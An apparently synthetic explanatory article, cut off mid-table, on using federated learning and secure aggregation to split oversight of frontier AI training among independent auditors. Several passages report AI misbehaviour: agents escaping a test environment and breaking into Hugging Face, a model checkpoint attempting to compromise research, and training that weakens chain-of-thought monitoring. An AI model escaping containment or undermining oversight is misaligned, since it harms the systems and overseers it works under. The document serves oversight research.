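# Federated learning as a model for dividing oversight of frontier AI training among independent auditors

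## Federated learning, training oversight, and how the two were connected

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties. Each party, or client, works on its own data and sends back only the changes it proposes to the model. A team at Google named the method in 2016, with mobile phones in mind. In training oversight, people outside an AI company check the company's claims about how it built a model. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has connected the two because both involve letting someone compute an answer from information they must not see. If the connection holds, several auditors might together verify the training of a leading company's model without any one of them seeing the whole process.

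### How a model is trained

A neural network is a large mathematical function, and its weights, a list of numbers that can run into the billions and beyond, fix what it does. Training usually begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. For each step the training program takes a batch of examples, such as passages of text, and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts them. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise, and shifts each weight a little the other way:

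$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $b$ for the batch, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The step is then repeated with the next batch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large runs in which hundreds or thousands of specialised chips carry out thousands or millions of these steps, with the weights split across the chips because no single chip has enough memory for them.

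The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state (the running figures it uses to size the next steps). Developers keep checkpoints so that a run can restart after a failure. Checkpoints also matter to auditors, because the finished weights contain no readable list of the batches that produced them. Finding out what a model learned from therefore requires records made during training.

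### One round of federated learning

Ordinary training assumes that all the batches sit in one data centre. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had in view data that perhaps should never get there, such as everything people type on their phones, passwords included. Their method leaves the data in place and moves the model. One round goes like this:

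1. A central server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ runs the ordinary training loop on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and arrives at its own version of the weights, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends its result back. The difference between $w_{t+1}^k$ and $w_t$ is its model update; the examples themselves stay where they are.
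4. The server takes a weighted average, which becomes the new shared model:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the participating clients hold together. A client with 300 examples thus counts three times as much as a client with 100.

Averaging the weights of two networks does not always give a useful model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition networks, each trained on 600 images that the other never saw. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network. In federated learning, every client begins the round from the same weights, $w_t$. Because clients can do a lot of work before they report, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a scheme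 that synchronises after every gradient step.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described the system that Google then built on this. Phones check in with the server only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. From the perhaps tens of thousands that check in during a given window, the server typically picks a few hundred. It ignores those that respond too late and abandons the round if too few respond.

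Keeping data on the phone does not by itself keep it secret, because the update sent to the server can reveal it. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that in a simple language model with one weight per word, the non-zero entries of the gradient correspond exactly to the words the user typed. Google addressed this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any individual one.

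### What a frontier run is, and why outsiders want to check it

Definitions of "frontier" differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. The research group Epoch AI counts language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for the model Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and developers may well have run larger ones since. At the $10^{15}$ operations per second that Shavit assumes for one NVIDIA H100 chip, the Grok 4 run would take 5.8 million chip-days, or 58 days on 100,000 chips at full speed. Real chips run below full speed, so the true figure is higher.

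Although a run of this size is hard to hide, a developer can easily hide its purpose. Shavit observed that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in the code and the data. Tests on the finished model are of limited help. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) noted that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from someone who can only query it, whereas an auditor who knows the training data knows where to look. It is therefore often worth checking claims about the run itself, such as how much compute it used, whether the training text included code for breaking into computers, and what share of the steps used reinforcement learning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds which safety evaluations the developer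 ran, and when during training.

Outsiders now mostly take such claims on trust. Brundage and colleagues think this unwise, given the record of self-assessment by companies in other industries, and they list users, insurers, investors and policymakers among those who need stronger assurance. The motive is stronger between states, because a government may refuse to limit its own AI development unless it can confirm that a rival keeps to the same limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes this argument from the history of arms control.

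### The trouble with one trusted auditor

The simplest remedy is to show a verifier everything. For their checks, Choi and colleagues assumed that the developer would give its training data, code and checkpoints to a trustworthy verifier, who would keep them safe. They left the problem of confidentiality to future work.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer has reason to keep private, including weights, architecture, training methods and datasets, and what an evaluator may need to see. Most of the items are on both lists. If $P_M$ is what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ is what the evaluator requires, there is a privacy problem whenever $P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing$. The evaluator also has secrets, above all test questions, which lose their value once a developer trains on them.

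Giving an auditor the whole record creates a second place from which it can leak, and a thief can target whichever is less secure. The auditor can also misuse what it knows by favouring a competitor or pressuring the developer. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could concentrate information and power, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* brief acknowledges that a third party that all sides trust may be hard to find. Placing an embedded evaluator inside the developer, with access close to an employee's, keeps the files on site but still requires everyone to trust that evaluator. Dividing the trust among several auditors is appealing because each sees only part of the record, and machines compute on the rest without anyone reading it.

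### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vocabulary for this. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is an old example, since the public learns the totals but nobody learns how a neighbour voted. The paper named three obstacles to such arrangements. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applied the scheme to AI and added a fourth obstacle, the edit problem.

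The copy problem is that whoever receives information controls it from then on. Once an auditor has a checkpoint, no technical barrier prevents the auditor from passing it on, though a court may punish the auditor afterwards. The bundling problem is that one fact often cannot be shared, or cannot be credible, without others. A customer who shows a barman a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address. Similarly, a developer who wants to show that a run stayed under a compute limit may have to open logs that also disclose the model's architecture and failed experiments.

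The edit problem, by contrast, is a risk to the auditor. A developer could remove one dataset from the list before handing it over, and the auditor would have no way of telling. An outside overseer with full access can deal with all three problems, but that overseer is then an even better-informed party, and someone has to oversee it too. This recursive oversight problem is the general form of the single-auditor dilemma.

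Against these obstacles Trask and colleagues set five components, which a system may need in different mixtures. Applied to a training run, they look like this:

1. *Input privacy* lets someone process information without seeing it. An auditor's program could search the training data for code that exploits software flaws and return a count, while the auditor never reads a line of the data.
2. *Output privacy* keeps the recipient from working back from the answer to the secret. A developer might release "under the limit" and withhold the exact amount of compute, which could help a rival to estimate the model's size.
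3. *Input verification* shows that the information comes from where it should. The count in the first example is worthless unless the program searched the data that the run really used, as opposed to a cleaned copy.
4. *Output verification* shows that the computation was the agreed one. If a developer reports a score on a safety test for a certain checkpoint, the auditor needs evidence that the test code ran unaltered on that checkpoint.
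5. *Flow governance* settles who can change the rules. A new query on the checkpoints might need the consent of the developer and of two auditors out of three.

Privacy and verification conflict here. Verifying paper records requires reading them, as a tax auditor reads accounts. Trask and colleagues' main claim is that cryptography and secure hardware reduce this conflict, so that even a small organisation could audit information to which it has no access. This is right in principle but was premature for frontier training, and Shavit judged in 2023 that the cryptographic methods required too much computation to scale to the largest runs. Trask and colleagues concede that no tool will ever fully solve the copy problem. They also concede that enforcing an information flow precisely does not make it a good one; its designers still decide whom it serves.

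They list federated learning as one tool among many, and only under input privacy. Plain federated averaging gives the server no proof that a client trained honestly or on real data. An auditor needs that proof, so an oversight scheme must also use other tools.

### The tools in brief

An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program the enclave is running.

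Secret sharing splits a value into pieces so that it can be recovered only by combining a set number of them. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without telling each other their bank balances.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone ran a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. A commitment is a short fingerprint (a hash) of some data, which the owner publishes so that others can detect any later change to the data. In Shavit's proposal, the chips themselves log fingerprints of the weights at random moments during training, and an inspector can later demand the matching weights.

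### From training on private data to auditing private models

Much of the connection comes from PySyft, an open-source library for federated learning from a community (now a nonprofit) called OpenMined. *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) presented an early version, with multi-party computation and differential privacy (the addition of measured noise to protect individual records) built in. On a small housing dataset, this prototype took 10.1 seconds to do what ordinary software did in 0.22, about 46 times as long. It also had no mechanism to ensure that every participant behaved honestly. That gap would make it unusable for an audit, though hospitals pooling scans in good faith could perhaps accept it.

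Others soon saw a use in oversight. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a survey of ways to make developers' claims checkable, discussed federated learning alongside encrypted computation. It presented federated learning as useful to data owners, and suggested that encrypted computation might let developers share sensitive models with auditors more safely. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) likewise proposed that third-party auditors use multi-party computation to verify claims without direct access to sensitive material.

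Bluemke and colleagues made the comparison explicit in 2023. They compared common problems in data privacy with those in AI governance and called external scrutiny of models the one "most analogous" to federated learning. Bonawitz and colleagues used the slogan of bringing the code to the data instead of the data to the code. In federated learning, the code is a training program and the data are somebody's messages. In an audit, the code is a test and the "data" are a company's model. The developer takes the place of the phone, though one holder of secrets now faces many observers instead of the reverse. Bluemke and colleagues also described a network, which they likened to existing federated learning networks, where many interest groups submit evaluations that run on the model owner's machines and only the results are sent back.

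They also proposed that several parties might govern one model. Organisations that had pooled data, chips or talent to build it could keep a joint say in how it is sold. A company could share control with an outside body to prove that it obeys a rule, since that body would then know how and when the model runs. Researchers could get access to an especially sensitive model only if several parties, such as funders and groups that protect vulnerable people, all approved. Multi-party computation would enforce these arrangements by making forbidden uses technically impossible, whereas a contract can only deter them through the risk of a lawsuit.

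Bluemke and colleagues offered only an analogy and a list of uses, without a protocol or an experiment, and the models in their examples already exist when the checking starts. In practice, PySyft has also been used mainly on existing systems. In a 2023 pilot under the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, outside researchers used it to study the video platform Dailymotion. They wrote their code against mock data, and the company reviewed it and ran it on the real data. They found that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner (2025) describe the pilot in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* and add that in the deployments up to then, the owner could refuse any question. An auditor whom the developer can veto is a weak check, and Beers and Toner look to legislation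 to fix this.

After a trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic on a public model, the software was then used on a proprietary one. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report running private test prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave, in a design meant to keep the prompts from Google and the weights from the testers. This is an advance on 2018, but a test on a finished model takes one program and a short time, while a training run takes thousands of chips and several months. Federated learning researchers have met the same difficulty. *ExclaveFL* (2024), which looks for ways to support claims about how a federated model was produced, argues that an ordinary attestation captures only the state at the start of training, whereas the claims depend on what happened after that.

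## Naming the claims, the parties and what each must not see

The designer of an audit has to list the claims it will test before choosing any tools, because the auditors may not get to look at anything else. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Auditors need a say in the list of claims, because even an honest investigation on such terms can miss important problems.

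### Five claims about a training run

The plainest claim concerns compute. For a standard language model, researchers often estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. An auditor who can confirm $N$ and $D$ can work out $C$, although the developer will want to keep both numbers secret. The formula covers one successful run. Abandoned runs and side experiments come on top, and the claim has to state whether they count.

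A developer can prove that a training run included a certain text by pointing to one batch. Proving that the run excluded something, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses, is much harder because the developer has to account for every batch. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a method for checking both kinds of claim, using quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour and occasional replays. They tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, far below frontier size.

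Claims about safety evaluations have to specify the checkpoint tested. According to the blog post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, an earlier checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued attempts to compromise research in 12% of test cases, and a later one in 7%. Otherwise, a developer could test only the later checkpoint and not disclose that it had used the earlier one internally.

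It is harder to establish what training rewarded, and the developer itself may get it wrong. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* says that OpenAI aims not to grade a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), because enough such grading should make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but that it had done so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models. Interviewing sincere employees would not have caught this error, but checking the reward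 code against the record of the run might have.

Lastly, passing an audit protects nobody if the developer then serves a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a service that answers only a small share of requests with a cheaper substitute, so most responses look normal. Its test needs only text from the service, but the auditor must have the advertised model's weights for comparison, which rules the test out for most proprietary models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) instead uses an enclave to sign a statement that ties the model's fingerprint to its audit result. A later statement ties both to a user's prompt and the response.

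All five claims depend on records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record: dataset versions, training scripts, software versions, settings such as the learning rate, chip types, and start and end times. The developer signs the list and binds it to the fingerprint of the finished model file, so that nobody can attach it to another model. The signature proves who signed the list and which file it concerns, but not that the list is accurate.

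### Four subgoals

How much would an auditor have to check to find out? Baker and colleagues start from a confidential declaration, in which the developer reports the large clusters of chips it owns and what it ran on them. They split the checking into four subgoals:

- **1A:** The declared work happened as the developer declared it.
- **1B:** The declared work complies with the rules. A developer might openly list a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.
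- **2A:** The known data centres did no large-scale undeclared computation.
- **2B:** No hidden data centres exist that are large enough to matter.

If all four hold, every large use of chips is on the list, and every entry is accurate and obeys the rules. This implies compliance, at least for work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months.

Verifying which model people use falls under 1A, because it means checking whether the declared model produced the outputs. Claims about data, evaluations and rewards need both 1A and 1B, because auditors must establish that the developer used the declared dataset, test or reward code, and then that it meets the rule. For compute, the categories depend on how the claim is worded. "This model took less than $10^{26}$ operations" falls under 1A and 1B, but "This company used less than $10^{26}$ operations on training this year" also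 requires 2A and 2B.

Auditors working in one company's offices can do little about 2B. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking AI chips through the supply chain, because covert data centres may be hard to detect and a developer could spread a run over many sites. That is largely work for governments. As Baker and colleagues point out, narrower claims don't require every subgoal, so a group of auditors can still verify useful things about one model without achieving 2B, but they must not present their verdict as covering the whole company.

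Where a claim does need all four, the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part:

$$P(\text{caught}) \approx \min(p_{1A},\, p_{1B},\, p_{2A},\, p_{2B})$$

Suppose auditors would catch a false declaration with 95% probability, a declared breach with 90%, a hidden data centre with 60% and undeclared computation in a known data centre with 20%. A rational cheat would choose the last, so the scheme as a whole would catch 20% of cheats. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat might combine small violations of several kinds, and that stricter thresholds for each subgoal would counter this. Dividing the declared work elaborately among auditors therefore achieves little if nobody can tell whether the declaration is complete.

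### The reversal

Federated learning researchers classify adversaries by their position in the system. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, lists whoever controls a client, whoever controls the server, the engineers who receive trained models, and people outside the system who receive the deployed model. It also distinguishes honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn from the messages they receive, from malicious parties, which also break the protocol.

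The same questions give different answers for oversight:

| | Federated learning | Oversight of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret? | Many clients, each with its own data | One developer; auditors also hold secret test questions |
| Who observes? | Mainly one server | Several auditors, and possibly a cloud operator |
| Who may lie? | Some clients; in stricter models, the server too | Above all the developer; also a captured auditor |
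| What comes out? | A sum of model updates, and then a trained model | A verdict on each claim, sometimes with a figure |
| Who must not collude? | The server with all the clients but one | The developer with its auditors or the chip maker; auditors with each other |

The motives differ too. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) assumes an honest or merely curious server, because a rational manager has no interest in damaging the model. A developer under audit, however, has a reason to want a false result, since it might get permission to release a model that would otherwise have to wait.

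The survey does allow for malicious clients. Averaging hides a client's false update among the others and usually dilutes it, but a client that can estimate what the others will send may be able to replace the shared model with its own. Secure aggregation alone does not solve this, because single-server protocols typically protect confidentiality against malicious participants but not the correctness of the result (*Distributed HDMM*, 2025). *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) defines a stronger version, in which clients must be able to detect a forged sum and a group of malicious clients must not be able to distort it much, and notes that this usually takes extra checks on whether inputs are valid. False inputs are a more serious problem in an audit than in a phone keyboard, where a few may reduce accuracy slightly, because the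 developer being audited supplies nearly all the input and one false entry can ruin the verdict.

Auditors of AI companies do not yet work to that standard. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and they can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and put the best existing practice at the lowest level.

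Research on outsourced training comes closer to the oversight case. In *OVIG* (2026), a model owner hires an untrusted provider to train a model further, and an audit committee checks the work by replay. As in oversight, the suspect is the party that does the training. But the training procedure there is public, whereas a frontier developer counts it among its most valuable secrets. A scheme for frontier training must therefore protect both sides. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, require both protections of a device that monitors a data centre's traffic. It must prevent the developer from smuggling out the results of hidden work and the verifier from extracting the developer's secrets.

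### Which parts of the federated design survive

Releasing only a small result still limits what leaks when a single party holds the secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting tests return little more than "pass" or "fail". A pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit, so a thousand reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 trillion. Small secrets are less safe, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility in a million, which may be enough to reveal a learning rate or the size of a dataset. Limits on the number of questions should therefore apply to all the auditors together, since they may pool their answers.

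Attested code also carries over to auditing, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that attestation typically proves only which program is running. Somebody still has to show that the program does what it should, and the survey suggests building it reproducibly from open source code. An audit program can be open source, but the developer's training code cannot, so at least one auditor has to read it in confidence or test it some other way.

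Oversight can also use thresholds as federated learning does. Some federated systems split a decryption key among the parties so that no single party can decrypt an individual contribution. In oversight, each new query could require the consent of the developer and two of the three auditors. One captured auditor could then neither force a query through nor block one that the others support, though the developer could still veto any query.

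Safety in numbers does not survive. Secure aggregation shows the server a sum, $S = x_1 + \dots + x_n$, and *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) points out what happens if the server colludes with every client except client $j$. Together they subtract what they already know:

$$x_j = S - \sum_{k \neq j} x_k$$

With hundreds of phones, a conspiracy that large is unlikely. With one developer, $n = 1$ and the sum is the secret itself. Three auditors who wanted to hide their findings from each other would also be too few for protection against collusion. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (2026) studies groups of $K$ users who compute a sum without a server, and its scheme withstands collusion up to a threshold of $K-3$. For three users the threshold is zero, because any two who pool their inputs can subtract them from the total and obtain the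 third.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model in a cloud operator's data centre, and assume for now that enclaves from one chip maker can handle the whole run. Auditor A checks the compute and reads the training code. Auditor B checks the data. Auditor C supplies hazardous test questions, such as questions about making pathogens. The parties review and approve the programs before an enclave runs them, as in the procedure Trask and colleagues set out for their tests. The last column names those who could break each protection, except the secret's owner, who can always reveal it.

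| Secret | Developer | Auditor A | Auditor B | Auditor C | Cloud operator | Chip maker | Who could break the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything | Fingerprint | Nothing | Test scores | Encrypted copy | Nothing | Cloud operator with chip maker |
| Training data | Everything | Fingerprint | Search results | Nothing | Encrypted copy | Nothing | Cloud operator with chip maker; B alone, given unlimited searches |
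| Training code | Everything | Everything | Nothing | Nothing | Encrypted copy | Nothing | A alone; cloud operator with chip maker |
| Hazardous test questions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Everything | Encrypted copy | Nothing | Cloud operator with chip maker |
| User data | Everything | Nothing | Counts | Nothing | Encrypted copy | Nothing | Developer alone; cloud operator with chip maker |

The cloud operator and the chip maker appear together in every row. An enclave proves what it is with a key that the chip maker vouches for. If the chip maker vouches for a false key, the cloud operator can pass off an ordinary machine as an enclave, and the owners will send it the means to decrypt their files. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) says that enclaves shift trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer.

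Some of these parties may be the same company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the enclave tests on Gemini Flash Lite ran in Google's own cloud. Because Google was both developer and cloud operator, it would have needed only the chip maker's help to read the evaluators' questions. An outside check on the enclave reduces this risk. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*, which Google commissioned, notes that the enclave system now works with a separate attestation service from Intel. On Intel hardware, however, the auditor must still trust the chip maker.

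A dishonest chip maker could also help the developer lie by vouching for a record of training that never happened. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that two rival blocs each supply a security processor and that the device lock down if their outputs differ. Outsiders would then only have to trust that the blocs are not colluding. The paper also suggests examining a random one in 1,000 finished devices, which would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Sampling is therefore a fair defence against hiding a large training run, which takes many compromised devices, but stealing a model may take just one, which sampling would catch only 0.1% of the time.

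The training code has the weakest protection in the table, since auditor A can leak it alone. A is also the only auditor who could spot a false claim about what the code rewards, so the developer needs to win over only A to get such a claim approved. Letting all three auditors read the code would make it harder to pass a false claim but would increase the risk of a leak. If each auditor has a 5% chance of leaking the code and a 5% chance of approving a false claim, and one objection blocks approval, then both risks are 5% with one reader. With three, the chance of a leak rises to about 14%, and the chance that a false claim passes falls to about 0.01%. These figures assume that the auditors fail independently, which is doubtful if the same developer pays all three.

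## Secure aggregation: what a sum hides, and what it hides from the checker

Secure aggregation gives a federated server the total of the clients' updates without revealing any individual update. An auditor similarly wants a correct answer computed from figures that stay secret. The protocol can provide this when many independent parties take part and a few false inputs do little harm. Neither condition holds in an audit of one developer, but the protocol has a narrower use when several developers report together.

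### The protocol step by step

Most later work builds on the protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, developed at Google. Take three clients that hold the numbers 5, 9 and 4, and a server that should learn only the sum, 18. The arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap round at 100: 104 becomes 4, and −10 becomes 90. (A real update has one number for every weight. Clients first round these to whole numbers, and the protocol treats each entry in the same way.)

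1. *Agreeing on keys.* Each client makes a private key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys round. By combining its own private key with another client's public key, a client gets a number that the other client can also compute but the server cannot. The pair uses this number as a seed to generate a random mask. Say that clients 1 and 2 get the mask 37, clients 1 and 3 get 62, and clients 2 and 3 get 18.
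2. *Sharing secrets.* Each client splits its private key into shares and sends one, encrypted, to every other client. Any group that holds a set number of shares, the threshold, can rebuild the key.
3. *Committing.* In each pair, the client with the lower number adds the mask and the other subtracts it. The clients then send the server these results:

$$5 + 37 + 62 = 104 \equiv 4$$
$$9 - 37 + 18 = -10 \equiv 90$$
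$$4 - 62 - 18 = -76 \equiv 24$$

4. *Unmasking.* The server adds the three values: $4 + 90 + 24 = 118 \equiv 18$.

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the total. By itself, client 1's masked value of 4 reveals nothing about its input, because the random masks were equally likely to turn any input into a 4.

The protection also holds if one client colludes with the server. If client 1 tells the server its two masks, the server can remove them from the other clients' values, but the mask of 18 between clients 2 and 3 remains. The server learns that their inputs add up to 13, which it could already have worked out from the total and client 1's input. If client 2 also colludes, the server can work out client 3's input.

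Step 2 is needed because phones often drop out halfway. Suppose client 3 loses its connection before sending its 24. The server is left with $4 + 90 = 94$, which still contains the masks 62 and 18. It collects enough shares from the remaining clients to rebuild client 3's private key, recomputes the two masks and subtracts them to get $94 - 80 = 14$, which is $5 + 9$.

The shares are points on a curve, which is a straight line when the threshold is two. To share the number 42, a client might pick the line $42 + 5x$ and give out its values at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore its value at $x = 0$, which is 42. One share alone reveals nothing about the number, because in the modular arithmetic that the method uses, every possible number has a line that passes through that share.

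Recovering masks this way creates a weakness. If client 3 was merely slow and its 24 arrives after all, the server can add the 62 and the 18 back and obtain 4, which is client 3's input. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that the client had dropped out. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and gives the other clients shares of that too. If client 3's private mask is 50, it sends 74, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 54. At the unmasking step, the server can ask for shares of a client's private mask if the client delivered, or of its private key if it dropped out, but honest clients never hand over both for the same client.

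### Tolerances and costs

The threshold has to be high enough to defeat a server that gives different clients different lists of who has dropped out. With 100 clients and a threshold of 51, the server would have to persuade one group of 51 that client 3 had vanished and another group of 51 that it had delivered, and there are not 102 clients. Clients that collude with the server will supply both kinds of share, so with $n$ clients, $c$ of them colluding, the threshold $t$ must satisfy

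$$2t > n + c$$

If 33 of 100 clients collude, the threshold must be 67, so the protocol can also tolerate 33 dropouts.

Masking made messages larger, though not by much. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries, each client sent and received 1.73 times as much data as it would have sent without protection. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues, 2019) attributes most of this increase to the wider entries that masking requires. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can take up 26 bits, so every masked entry has to be 26 bits wide, which alone makes the data 1.625 times as large.

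Dropouts slowed the protocol far more. In the 2017 prototype, with 500 clients and 100,000 entries, the server needed 2 seconds if every client stayed, 62 seconds if 10% dropped out and 143 seconds if 30% did. The server had to regenerate the mask for every pair of lost and surviving clients. At 10%, that meant 50 lost clients and 450 survivors, or 22,500 masks. In practice, Google could run the protocol on no more than hundreds of phones at a time.

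Later designs removed most of this work. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presented a version, usually called SecAgg+, in which each client exchanges masks with only a few randomly chosen neighbours. Zhou's *NFSA* (2026) removes the messages that clients send each other through the server.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Aion*, changed the masks themselves. Each client $i$ picks one secret, $m_i$, and gives shares of it to a small group of aggregators once, at the start. In round $r$ it adds a single mask, $F(m_i, r)$. The function $F$ has a useful property:

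$$F(m_1, r) + F(m_2, r) = F(m_1 + m_2, r)$$

The equation holds up to a small error, which the protocol rounds away. The aggregators add up their shares, rebuild only the sum of the secrets, and use it to compute the total mask. If a client drops out, they can leave it out without rebuilding its mask. With 1,024 clients, 8 aggregators and 10,000 entries, aggregation took 0.09 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for SecAgg+.

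Ten thousand entries is tiny compared with the billions of weights in a language model, so we can't conclude much about frontier training from these timings. But even the 2017 protocol is fast enough to add up a few numbers from a few companies.

### Splitting an update between servers

Clients can do without pairwise masks if they have two servers that will not pool what they receive. Each client splits its number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each server:

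| | Input | Part for server A | Part for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | 71 | 34 |
| Client 2 | 9 | 20 | 89 |
| Client 3 | 4 | 58 | 46 |
| Sum (modulo 100) | 18 | 49 | 69 |

Each server publishes only the sum of its column, and adding the two sums gives the total, $49 + 69 = 118 \equiv 18$. Clients don't have to agree on keys with each other, and one can drop out after sending its parts without affecting the result. But if the two servers combine the parts they received, they can recover every input.

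*DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) gives the servers' job to a committee drawn at random from the clients. Each client sends shares of its update to the committee members, who add up what they receive and return only the sums. For 100,000 clients with 100,000 entries each, this was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocol of its type. But with a million clients and a million entries, each committee member would have to download over 12 gigabytes per round. A larger committee would reduce this to about 269 megabytes, with less of a speed advantage. The design assumes that the server is curious but follows the rules. A malicious server that could choose the committee could fill it with accomplices, so Mehmood and colleagues say that protection against such a server needs a trusted public source of randomness for the draw.

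Institutions with different interests may be more credible than a committee of phones. *WW-FL* (Marx, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who splits data between the police, a court and a private company in the same country. Clients split the training data itself among servers, which train on it by secure multi-party computation, so no single server sees the data or the model, and no client sees the model. One round of training LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, took under five minutes for a group of 10 clients. The prototype assumes that the servers follow the protocol, and it also relies on a trusted helper.

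Marx and colleagues admit that in some countries it may be hard to find three or four bodies that can guarantee not to collude. The same doubt would apply to auditors acting as the servers in an oversight scheme. Two auditing firms that depend on the same few developers for their income are a worse choice than one firm and a foreign regulator.

### What a single update reveals

A server that sees an individual update can sometimes recover the training data from it. Consider a neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a number called the bias, and fires only if the result is positive. When only one training example $x$ makes it fire, the gradient for its weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, so dividing the first by the second gives $x$. For example, if the weight gradients are 0.6 and 0.2 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the input was (3, 1).

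In a batch, several examples usually activate the same neuron, and their contributions are summed in that neuron's gradient. Older attacks could therefore recover an example only if it was the only one to activate some neuron. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that subtracts each recovered example from the rest of the gradient. This leaves other neurons with a single example's contribution, so the attack can recover and subtract those examples too.

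Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, use the same idea on text. The first four rows below are as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report them:

| Attack | Model | Data behind the update | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trap weights", set by a dishonest server | First layer of 1,000 neurons | 100 examples | About half |
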